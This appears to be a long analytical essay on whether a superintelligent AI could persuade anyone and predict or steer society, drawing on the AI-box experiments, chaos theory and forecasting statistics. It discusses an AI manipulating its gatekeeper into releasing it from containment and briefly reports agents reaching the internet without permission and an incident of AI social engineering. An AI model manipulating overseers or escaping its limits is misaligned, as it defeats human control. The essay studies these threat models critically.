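A player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the points in their games, and one rated 800 points above should take about 99%. The formula uses only the players' ratings, which are calculated from earlier games, and no information about openings or endgames. Anyone can check its predictions against later games.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, cites Go as evidence that progress in AI does not stop at the human level. It reports that computers went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence about Go, but weaker evidence about persuasion. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, while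 an AI that argues with itself does not find out whether a human would have been persuaded.

Persuasion has no equivalent of the Elo system in chess. Nobody has ranked politicians, salespeople and chatbots on one scale that predicts who will persuade whom, and most conversations have no agreed winner. Above all, nobody has watched a persuader far better than the best humans try to persuade a large number of people. We therefore don't know whether such a persuader would succeed 60% of the time or 99%.

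Some writers think we could not have learned from the past what a superintelligence could do. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines Yudkowsky objecting to comparisons with clever humans because nothing in civilisation's experience prepares us for a gap this large. If so, we can't use that experience to predict with confidence how the gap would affect a conversation.

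A good enough theory can justify confidence without a track record. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk sceptical of AI doom, recalls that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos had no earlier atomic explosions to go by, so they did a calculation, which they trusted because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Psychology does not have a theory of persuasion that good.

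Chess also differs from persuasion in that a weak player has no simple way to avoid losing, while a person whom an AI asks for a favour can keep saying no. The important question is whether people will keep refusing. We can't learn this from chess, but we might from a game that Yudkowsky devised.

### The AI-box experiments

The game grew out of an old proposal to make AI safe by sealing it in a computer and letting it exchange only text with its makers. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade its makers to let it out. When one proponent said that nothing could ever make him do so, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI.

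One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. The rules that Yudkowsky published in 2002 forbid the AI player from offering real money or making real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical, simply refusing, or dropping out of character. Afterwards, neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both consent.

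Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, which required only a minimum time and a promise of secrecy. He says he kept to the AI player's rules in both anyway. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. His 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

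His record is therefore three wins in five. A standard 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, but that assumes the games were a random sample. This assumption fails because the early opponents had argued for boxing AI, while the later ones, in his judgement, were mostly curious.

Other people have played since. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two wins in 2013 after a loss earlier that year. One win was as the gatekeeper and the other as the AI, so they were not both escapes. Tuxedage also found the original rules inadequate and wrote a modified set. Another player described a session at length in 2015, and in 2024 a player who had let the AI out published *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*. Nobody keeps a record of all the games, and a gatekeeper who refused throughout an uneventful two-hour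 game has little reason to write about it, so the published results probably overstate how often the AI wins.

If the reports are honest, they refute the claim that text alone could never persuade someone who has firmly resolved to say no. A single case is enough, and here the persuader was only human and had only a couple of hours. The gatekeepers were certain to win if they kept refusing, but some gave in, which is a reason to worry about any safety plan that relies on one determined person.

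Critics have reason to discount the results because the transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. In a discussion called *About the AI Box Experiment*, one reader said nothing about the chats could rationally convince him until he saw them, and others debated whether the gatekeepers might have been Yudkowsky's confederates. Someone pointed out that a transcript could also be faked.

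Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy was that anyone who read how a gatekeeper gave in would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He is probably right, but secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether those readers would be correct. By contrast, the researchers who filmed the power light in one of his security examples published their method, so others can repeat it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results of his games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

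Hal Finney, a cryptographer, suggested a partial remedy at the time. Before the game, outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public and offer reasons for keeping the AI boxed, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. The conversation during the game would stay private, but a change of mind would be more impressive.

Another problem is that a gatekeeper in the game loses at most a modest prize, whereas a real one might be risking everyone's life. Real gatekeepers would also have more to gain, since a real AI might be able to cure diseases. The rules help the AI player by letting them dictate the result of any test the gatekeeper proposes, and by forbidding the gatekeeper to consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. A committee would be closer to how institutions guard dangerous things,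 and we can't infer from his results how one would do.

The original question has also lost some of its practical importance, because companies now routinely connect their AIs to the internet. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that got onto the internet without permission that year, and mentions a July incident at Anthropic that involved social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access or information. The incident shows that an AI agent may try to manipulate people without anyone asking it to, but not how often it would succeed against someone who expected the attempt.

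### "The AI will be smarter than that"

Aaronson made a broader complaint in November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI to work on safety. Answering questions after a talk, which he published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that Yudkowsky met every safety proposal with "yes, but the AI will be smarter than that." By this reasoning, the AI will have foreseen whatever people try and devised a countermeasure they could not imagine. Aaronson called this a "fully general counterargument".

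He did not say that the reply was false. He said that if it is valid, we are doomed by hypothesis and might as well enjoy the time we have left. He considered it more likely, and more useful to assume, that AI will develop gradually enough for people to learn from its failures. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it doesn't show whether the reply is true.

A general argument can be correct without helping anyone judge a particular safeguard. "The grandmaster will find an answer to that" is a good reply to nearly any plan that a beginner proposes, but it doesn't help distinguish a good plan from a bad one. Someone who gives the same reply to a locked door, a committee and a decision never to switch the machine on has not thought about any of them. It would be more useful to name the weak assumption behind a safeguard, which in the Rowhammer example is an assumption about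 how the memory chips behave.

*Wizards and prophets of AI draft for comment*, an essay sceptical of predictions of doom, takes the complaint further by criticising the view that intelligence "approaches omnipotence" as it increases without limit. One reader replied that an AI need not be omnipotent, only more capable than anything humanity can muster against it. The United States today has roughly as many people as the whole world had in 1200, and it would obviously win a war against that world. This answers the charge of omnipotence well. But the United States would win with aircraft and missiles, so the comparison supports the claim that an AI could defeat us more than the claim that it could talk us into anything.

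It is also unfair to accuse Yudkowsky of treating a superintelligence as omnipotent, because his dialogue names limits. Asked whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light, Soberskeptic says that nobody can know, and Oldhand says no. Present physics strongly implies that it is impossible, and observation seems to support this. If any civilisation could travel much faster than light, even one fast-growing species would soon have spread everywhere, yet we see no sign that anyone has mined our asteroids or enclosed the stars in solar panels. Readers objected that life might be so rare that nobody else is out there. This objection weakens the argument from observation but doesn't affect the argument from physics. Oldhand also never suggests that a superintelligence could make a valid proof invalid.

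Neither of these is a limit on social influence, and the dialogue does not name one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also takes the danger seriously, but as mentioned earlier, it doubts that an AI could convince just anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. A social limit would be hard to support with the kind of evidence Oldhand uses for the limit on travel. The empty sky is evidence of a travel limit because many civilisations might have had the chance to fill it, but we have not seen many superintelligences try to persuade people and fail.

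Still, some limits follow from very few assumptions. An AI cannot influence someone if nothing it does reaches them, even indirectly. If two superintelligences want opposite results in the same referendum, they cannot both succeed, so "any society, any outcome" cannot be true of both. The claim therefore needs at least the condition that the AI has no comparable opponent, which its defenders seldom state.

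### Five claims in place of "anything"

"Anything" combines tasks that differ enormously in difficulty. The claims in this table are more specific, and each has its own way of failing.

| A superintelligence could… | What would count against this |
|---|---|
| shift someone's opinion in one conversation, by more than the best human persuaders can | AIs keep improving at other tasks, but their effect on opinions levels off at or below that of the best humans |
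| get someone to act against their own interest, more often than a skilled human can | People with their own money at stake refuse AIs as often as they refuse skilled humans, even as the AIs improve |
| move a chosen individual who expects the attempt | Particular people, named beforehand, hold out against one improved AI after another |
| move a population against organised opposition | AI campaigns work when nobody answers them, but their effect disappears when opponents reply |
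| produce a chosen political crisis on schedule | Attempts lead to the right crisis at the right time no more often than chance would |

None of these observations would strictly refute the claim beside it, but each would lower the odds that the claim is true.

The claim about opinions is the easiest to test, and persuasion experiments already measure such effects. It is also the least frightening, because a change in opinion may not change behavior. Someone may agree in a chat that a tax is too high and still vote as they always have.

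Narayanan and Kapoor most directly deny the claim that a superintelligence could get people to act against their own interest. To test it, both sides would have to agree in advance on what a person's interest is. Otherwise a believer could count every regretted purchase as evidence for the claim, while a sceptic could say that anyone who gave money away must have wanted to.

The AI-box games test whether a specific person who expects the attempt can be persuaded, though a volunteer is not quite the same as a target specified in advance. An AI that needs one particular judge's help has a much harder task than an AI that needs help from any one of a hundred officials. If each official independently has only a 3% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A rather weak persuader could therefore be dangerous if it were free to choose its targets.

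That calculation assumes that nobody reports the attempts. Suppose instead that each approach has a 3% chance of success and a 5% chance of leading to a report that ends the effort. The AI's chance of succeeding before someone reports it then cannot exceed 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%, however many officials it approaches. The numbers are invented, but they show that an AI's prospects may depend as much on whether people report odd requests as on how persuasive it is.

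Organised opposition makes a similar difference when a campaign targets a whole population. Evidence that a campaign moves opinion when nobody answers it does not settle whether it would still work when newspapers, rival parties and the AIs they use are all replying.

The claim about a political crisis is the most demanding, because the outcome and the date both have to be right. It would also be easy to score. If governments in some country fall about once in four years, the chance that one falls in any given month is about 2%. Suppose a believer says an AI would have a 50% chance of bringing down the government in a month named beforehand. A success would multiply the odds in the believer's favour by about 24, and a failure would roughly halve them. Nobody should run this experiment, so the evidence will have to be indirect. A sceptic can argue that the AI would fail because politics is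 too unpredictable for anyone to keep to a schedule.

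## The claim that society cannot be predicted

People have at least four reasons for thinking nobody could predict a society. Its future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Its members react to forecasts and to one another. Tiny accidents can have enormous effects. The best human forecasters may already be about as accurate as anyone can be, given how much depends on chance. Any one of these reasons could be sound even if the others are not, and some of them would hinder a superintelligence much less than us.

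### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Popper gave the argument from discovery in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book attacking theories that claim to have found the laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, summarizes the argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, so we cannot predict the course of history.

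The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defends the middle step in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), with an example from Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

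Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods. But this leaves open whether one predictor could predict another's results. A teacher can often tell what a pupil will work out next week, because the teacher worked it out years ago. If a superintelligence had already made the discoveries that human scientists would make over the next twenty years, Popper's argument would not rule out its predicting them. It still couldn't predict its own later discoveries, or those of an equally capable rival, which might matter more than any that humans made.

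MacIntyre also argues from logic. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could forecast which statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's theorem covers proofs of any length, while mathematicians can write only a limited number of pages in a decade. A program could in principle check every proof up to that length. The search would take far too long in practice, but logic doesn't rule it out. Forecasters can also reasonably predict that someone will soon prove a conjecture without knowing the proof themselves.

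One recent forecast fits Popper's argument badly. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, published predictions about AI up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its social effects were on the whole wrong, even about the direction. If new knowledge were the main obstacle to prediction, one would expect the predictions about the technology to be the less accurate ones. Kokotajlo could predict what AI systems would do without having to invent them.

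Popper said his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and that economists could still test theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, discussed where the critique goes too far. It seems strongest for forecasts about the next century and weaker for forecasts of next month's election, which seldom depends on a discovery that someone has yet to make.

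### People who react

Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of MacIntyre's book, lists his sources of unpredictability: new concepts, people's own undecided choices, the game-like character of social life, and accident. From these he concludes that our social order is beyond anyone's control. His statement that "No one is or could be in charge" is close to the strongest form of the unpredictability claim.

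His point about undecided choices is that nobody can predict a decision they have yet to make. An observer might be able to predict it for them, but an observer who is also going to influence them has to foresee their own undecided actions as well. This limit applies to manipulators, who always intend to act, but planning mostly requires conditional predictions. A burglar who hasn't decided whether to ring the doorbell can still know that the dog will bark if he does.

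Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a published forecast, but loses half a point for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%, because her supporters relax. If a pollster announces 60%, she gets 55%. If the pollster announces 56.7%, she loses about 3.3 points and the forecast comes true. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast that comes true in this way exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast. The pollster has to know how voters react, which adds a possible source of error, but their reaction does not make prediction impossible. A predictor can also avoid influencing the outcome by keeping its forecasts secret.

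Prediction is harder when the other person is trying to prevent it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who tosses the coin fairly each time will win half the games on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. People can therefore deliberately limit how well they can be predicted. But most people choose heads or tails themselves, and in the 1950s engineers at Bell Labs built machines that beat human players by finding patterns in their choices.

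Real conflicts don't have the fixed rules of a game. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, presumably a much better general, lost. The player knows from the start which units will take part and where the fighting will end, whereas Lee did not even know that he was about to fight the battle. But Lee would surely have done better with more information, so his defeat is better evidence that he lacked information than that no one could have had it.

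Reacting to one another can also make people easier to predict. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Their answers converged because each person tried to guess what the stranger would guess.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The argument from small accidents has the firmest mathematical basis. In a *chaotic system*, tiny differences in the starting state grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that a superintelligence would have little *headroom* at some tasks, meaning that the best possible performance is not far above the best human performance. Headroom can be small because people already do a task almost perfectly, as in noughts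 and crosses, but the paper focuses on tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly.

Heninger (2023) works through an example from pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. A player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible and so needs to know where it will go.

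Let *b* be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk, and let θ be the angle at which it strikes the surface. Then:

> b = R sin θ

Now imagine two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance *db₀* apart. They strike the disk at angles that differ by *dθ*, where:

> db₀ = R cos θ dθ

A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so the difference doubles, and the two paths now diverge at an angle of 2 *dθ*. By the time the balls have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the gap between them is at least:

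> db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db₀ ≥ (2L / R) db₀

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger. After *N* bounces:

> db_N ≥ 5ᴺ db₀

If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is:

> 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm

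This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

A more intelligent player would do no better, because the geometry is already simple. A more precise launch would not help much either. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, and that error would grow too.

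Better measurement does help until it reaches that limit, but the returns are poor. The number of bounces before the error reaches 2 cm is roughly:

> N = log(2 cm / starting error) / log 5

A player who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to about twelve. That limit is low for so much added precision, but a predictor that reached it could still predict more than three times as far ahead as the first player.

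### From pinball to a society

The result for pinball is convincing because every step is a calculation. To reach a similar result for a society, somebody would have to show four things:

- Small differences grow instead of dying out.
- They grow quickly compared with the period of the forecast.
- They change the outcome that the forecast is about, as well as the details.
- Some of the initial uncertainty would remain however well anyone measured.

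The usual evidence that small differences grow into large ones is stories about accidents. MacIntyre mentions William III, who died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Pascal's suggestion that the history of Rome would have changed if Cleopatra had had a different nose. These stories show that small causes sometimes matter, but not how often. People remember this molehill because a king died, and nobody has counted the similar accidents that made no difference. Societies also correct many disturbances, as when a deputy takes over from a minister who falls ill.

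AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) looks for more systematic evidence of chaos and finds the clearest in traffic, where the flow rate can vary chaotically. Financial markets also show some evidence of chaos, but it is hard to distinguish from noise, and traders would exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared. AI Impacts acknowledges having little expertise on society and considers both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour plausible. It leaves the question of whether one person can have a lasting effect on history to historians.

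Errors grow at very different speeds in different chaotic systems. In brain tissue, an error can multiply in less than a second. The churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic too, but according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), its errors probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much, so they hardly matter to a forecast for next year. A society could likewise be quite predictable over a month even if it is chaotic over a century.

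Predictability also depends on which outcome is being forecast. Heninger and Johnson explain that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and historical averages then do better. Those averages are themselves good predictions, since July in London is reliably warmer than January. Similarly, an unpredictable flu outbreak might keep some voters at home without changing the result for a candidate who is twenty points ahead. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. This might be true of a society, but anyone who claims it is would need to show it.

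Atomic noise would limit social prediction only if chaos amplified it at every scale from molecules through brains to behaviour. If the noise averages out at any scale, the remaining uncertainty comes from things that a better-informed observer could measure. Brains seem to switch between chaotic and regular activity. When researchers flash a light at a human retina fewer than nine times a second, it responds to every flash in the same way, but above fifteen it responds chaotically. The smell-processing region of a rabbit's brain is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells something it has learned. AI Impacts thinks an unbroken chain of chaos is likely in some parts of the brain some of the time, but says this is hard to show.

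Even partial chaos in the brain counts against one version of the manipulation claim, in which an AI in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. That change sets off a sequence of events too subtle for any human to follow, ending with deadly factories. AI Impacts replies that "no intelligence in the world could make the sorts of predictions needed". That seems right if the AI speaks once and then waits. An AI that could watch events and keep intervening would not have to foresee the whole sequence, though this doesn't show that it could control the outcome.

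AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could rehearse by testing messages on a simulation of a person's brain, because the simulation would soon stop behaving like the original. This would rule out the most exact kind of rehearsal, but advertisers and con artists persuade with rough knowledge of how people tend to respond. AI Impacts accepts that such knowledge may be the best available. It suggests checking how far the most effective human brainwashing has gone, though it had not done so.

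### Whether the argument proves too much

According to the argument from chaos, a superintelligence could not plan well because planning requires prediction, and the world is full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict for long. A common objection is that the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan well either, yet people have landed on the Moon and returned safely.

Heninger replies that skilled players avoid the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim carefully and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They try to keep it away from the disks. He admits that this makes the game rather boring, and suspects that designers make the table release extra balls to bring back some chaos.

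This is the best reply, because it explains how people can plan successfully in a world with a lot of chaos. The Moon landing depended on the orbits of the Earth and Moon, which are very regular over a week. But the reply also weakens the conclusion, because a superintelligence could avoid the chaotic parts too, and it might find predictable routes that we have missed.

Chaos theory does not support the further claim, which a defender could add, that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities. If that were true, our own progress in prediction would be almost over. Weather is the standard example of chaos, yet forecasters have kept improving their forecasts for the next few days.

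Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a different reason to think the advantage would be small. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, and that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts points out that the data would look the same if leaders needed charisma as well as intelligence, and had to trade one for the other. It concludes that the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, but that the argument doesn't show it is close to zero.

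### What a forecasting error is made of

That leaves the view that human forecasters are already near the limit. To test it, we would need to know how much of their error comes from chance. Statisticians divide the error like this. Let *y* be the result, *x* the information available beforehand, *f*(*x*) the best possible prediction from that information, and *ŷ* the forecast someone actually makes. Then, provided the luck in the result is unrelated to the quirks of the forecast:

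> E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − f(x))² + Var(ŷ) + Var(y | x)

In words:

> expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

*Bias* is how far the forecaster's average prediction is from the best possible prediction. *Variance* is how much the prediction would change if the forecaster had learned from different past cases. *Irreducible error* is how much results vary among cases that look identical beforehand.

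Suppose a pollster forecasts a party's share of the vote. Her forecasts are on average 2 points too high, which adds 4 to her expected squared error. They vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, which adds another 4. The results vary around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points, which adds 9. Her expected squared error is therefore 17.

The pollster can estimate the total from her record, but not how much of it comes from bias, variance or chance. A total of 17 could equally consist of 12 from bias, 4 from variance and 1 from chance. She can learn even less from a single failure. If she predicts 54% and the party gets 48%, she knows that she was 6 points out, but not why.

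The unpredictability claim is open to the same objection as the manipulation claim. A defender can call any failure irreducible and, when forecasts improve, raise the supposed limit on accuracy, as the political scientist kept doing. Bias² and variance are never negative, so a forecaster's long-run error sets an upper limit on the irreducible part for anyone with the same information. But the claim needs a lower limit above zero, which no forecasting record provides.

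A lower limit has to come from somewhere else. We can repeat the same throw of the dice and watch the results vary, and Heninger calculated the limit for pinball from the size of an atom and the shape of the table. But we can't rerun an election from the same starting point, and nobody has a theory of society from which to calculate the limit.

A poor forecasting record can even be evidence that some of the error was avoidable. To show how little social scientists can predict, MacIntyre cites a 1975 finding that sophisticated economic forecasts for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had been less accurate than assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. But if that simple rule was more accurate, the forecasters could have avoided some of their error by using it.

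MacIntyre also proposed keeping careful records of predictive errors, and guessed that the errors would not be randomly distributed. Such records would help a defender of the unpredictability claim name the hard questions in advance.

### Two predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the charge differently, by comparing AI with humans. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that when it comes to forecasting "geopolitical events" such as elections, AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans". They are most confident of this when the people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

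The comparison makes it unnecessary to know the irreducible error. If a human team and an AI answer the same questions with the same information, chance contributes equally to both of their expected errors, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

> error(humans) − error(AI) = (bias² + variance)(humans) − (bias² + variance)(AI)

Suppose the humans' long-run squared error is 17 and the AI's is 12. Then the error that no forecaster could avoid is at most 12, so at least 5 of the humans' 17 was avoidable. If that gap held up over enough questions, it would refute the view that people were already near the limit. An AI's failure to beat people would be less decisive, because the AI might simply be a poor forecaster, so it would help to watch whether the accuracy of successive AIs levels off, as Scott Alexander proposed.

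So the predictions are falsifiable in principle, but several of their terms are loose enough to cause an argument about the result:

- **"Meaningfully."** With thousands of questions, statisticians could detect an advantage too small for anyone to care about. The essay gives no threshold.
- **"Trained humans."** This might mean a typical graduate of a forecasting course or a team of the best forecasters in the world. An AI could beat the first and lose to the second.
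- **"Simple automated tools."** A spreadsheet presumably counts. If the team could also consult the rival AI, it could copy the AI's forecasts and never lose by much.
- **"Geopolitical events."** An election next week is a very different problem from a war in five years' time. A set of easy questions would also make everyone look equally good.
- **"Self-interest."** The essay objects that some persuasion tests cost people nothing, while others only asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. It does not say what would count.
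- **"Will not be able to."** The essay gives no date. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe, so it is unclear how long the predictions are meant to hold.

Alexander later argued that evolution had never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be surprising if they had reached the highest accuracy possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant people working without tools. They think that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, and that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison. This is a fair answer to the point about evolution. But the more AI the human team uses, the less we could learn from a tie, so it matters that they mentioned only simple tools in their original prediction.

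The same reply changes the meaning of irreducible error. The original essay attributed it to randomness in the events themselves. In the reply, they say it can change with the available data, so better polling improves forecasts. A new poll doesn't make voters any less random, so the second meaning must include ignorance as well as chance. On that reading, their hypothesis is about computation. A machine gains a decisive advantage in chess by calculating faster, but they think that in forecasting, trained people with simple tools can already get almost everything out of the data. An AI could then win by gathering information that the humans lacked, and the two sides would need to agree beforehand whether such a win counts.

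It is less clear why irreducible error should limit persuasion. Even a forecaster with perfect judgement will sometimes be wrong, because chance affects events. But when someone refuses to hand over their savings, the usual explanation is that they want to keep them. The limit on persuasion would then depend on how firmly people protect their interests and whether any argument or trick could overcome that. We can't learn either from the randomness in elections, so the prediction about persuasion could fail even if the one about forecasting is correct.

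## Whether an unpredictable system can still be steered

Even if nobody, however intelligent, could predict what a country will be like in ten years, someone might still be able to control what it becomes. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C through a winter that no meteorologist could have forecast, because it only has to detect when the room is too cold and turn on the heating.

A controller must predict the effects of its own actions, for example that turning on the heating will warm the room, but usually only over a short time. How far ahead it must predict depends on how quickly it can respond, how strongly it can affect the system, and how fast errors grow in the meantime.

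### Playing pinball without forecasting it

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that tiny errors make the ball's path unpredictable after twelve bounces, and inferred that there is a limit to how well anyone could play. One critic replied that the calculation doesn't include a player, so it can't show how well someone using the flippers could do. The critic also asked whether the conclusion would change if the ball became unpredictable after 120 bounces instead. It would not, which suggests that the calculation does little to support the conclusion.

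The critic sees the professionals' habit of avoiding the disks as typical of control, because sensible people stay out of situations that only a genius could handle.

Reacting quickly enough can also replace prediction. The plasma in a fusion reactor is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple electronics hold it in place by correcting its movements even faster. A laboratory in Tokyo has built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors without modelling its opponent's psychology. A high-speed camera detects the shape the human hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning one almost at once. In matching pennies, tossing the coin protects a player against any forecaster, but not against an opponent who sees how it landed before choosing.

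The critic argues that a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes helps the controller. If a butterfly can start a hurricane by flapping its wings, a flap at some other moment could prevent one. But the controller would have to know which flap to make, and finding it seems to require the long forecast that chaos rules out. Other small disturbances would also affect the weather as much as the controller's.

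People have long hoped to control systems they cannot predict. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann listed weather modification among the possible results when he applied for money to run weather forecasts on an early computer in 1950. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes his motto from about that time, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1988 that von Neumann had been wrong about chaos, because a small push to a chaotic motion only produces a different chaotic motion. Two years later, three researchers at the University of Maryland found a way to control chaotic motion with small pushes.

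### Controlling chaos one step at a time

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) shows how to steer a chaotic system using the motions it already contains. There are typically infinitely many that would repeat forever if undisturbed. These motions are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system passes near them but never stays. Their method is to choose one of these motions, wait until the system comes close to it, and then keep the system there with small pushes.

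A pond of fish makes a simpler example than theirs. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the most the pond could hold, and suppose that next year's population is:

> x_next = r x (1 − x)

Here *r* measures how fast the fish breed. When *r* is 3.9, the population jumps about chaotically from year to year. One population, 1 − 1/*r* or about 0.744, would reproduce itself exactly, but it is unstable. If the population differs from it by a small amount *e*, then a year later the difference is:

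> e_next ≈ −1.9 e

The population overshoots to the other side of 0.744, and its distance from that value nearly doubles. A pond that starts only 0.001 away could have almost any population within about ten years.

Now suppose a manager can change *r* slightly, perhaps by altering how much she feeds the fish. A change of Δ*r* adds a second term:

> e_next ≈ −1.9 e + 0.19 Δr

She wants next year's difference to be zero, so she sets Δ*r* to about 10*e*. If the population is 0.001 too high, she raises *r* by 0.01, about a quarter of one per cent, and next year's population is almost exactly right. She corrects any remaining error the following year, before it can grow. By predicting only one year ahead each time, she can say what the population will be in ten years if she keeps adjusting *r*, though she still can't say what it would have been without her.

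Delay makes her job harder, and the longer the delay, the more she has to rely on prediction. If her figures were always five years out of date, each error would grow about 25-fold before she could respond. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes how to control systems that change as fast as the controller can react, or faster, by calculating each push one or more cycles in advance.

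In the method of Ott and colleagues, the controller doesn't need to know the system's equations, because it can estimate what it needs from past measurements. Later in 1990, experimenters applied the method to a metal ribbon that buckled chaotically in a changing magnetic field, and switched it at will between a motion that repeated every cycle and one that repeated every second cycle. Ott and Spano explain in *Controlling Chaos* (1995) that the sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction also allows tiny pushes to work. By contrast, a small push barely changes a system that repeats a stable motion, so producing a different motion requires rebuilding the system.

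The method has limits, though. The controller must wait for the system to come close, and the gentler the pushes, the longer the wait. In one of Ott and colleagues' examples, their formula implies that pushes a tenth as strong would make the average wait about fifteen times as long. A large disturbance can knock the system away and restart the wait, and if this happens often, the method is useless. The controller can also choose only among motions the system already has. For example, the manager can hold her pond at 0.744, but no small change in feeding will hold it at 0.9.

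So an unpredictable system can sometimes be controlled. But the pond doesn't show that societies can be steered, since a manager may have no way to control a society as reliably as feeding controls fish. Even weather is much harder to control than the pond. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their efforts every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

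### When short forecasts are enough

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, asked how much a long-range forecast is worth to someone who will receive better forecasts later. Their decision-maker could be a firm choosing how much to produce. In each period there is a best choice, θ, which changes over time. The firm loses money if its own choice, *X*, is far from θ, and it also pays to change *X*:

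> loss = ½(X_new − θ)² + ½α(X_new − X_old)²

The number α sets the cost of adjusting. Because the change in *X* is squared, one big change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the firm has a reason to look ahead. At the end of each period, it receives new forecasts for every future period.

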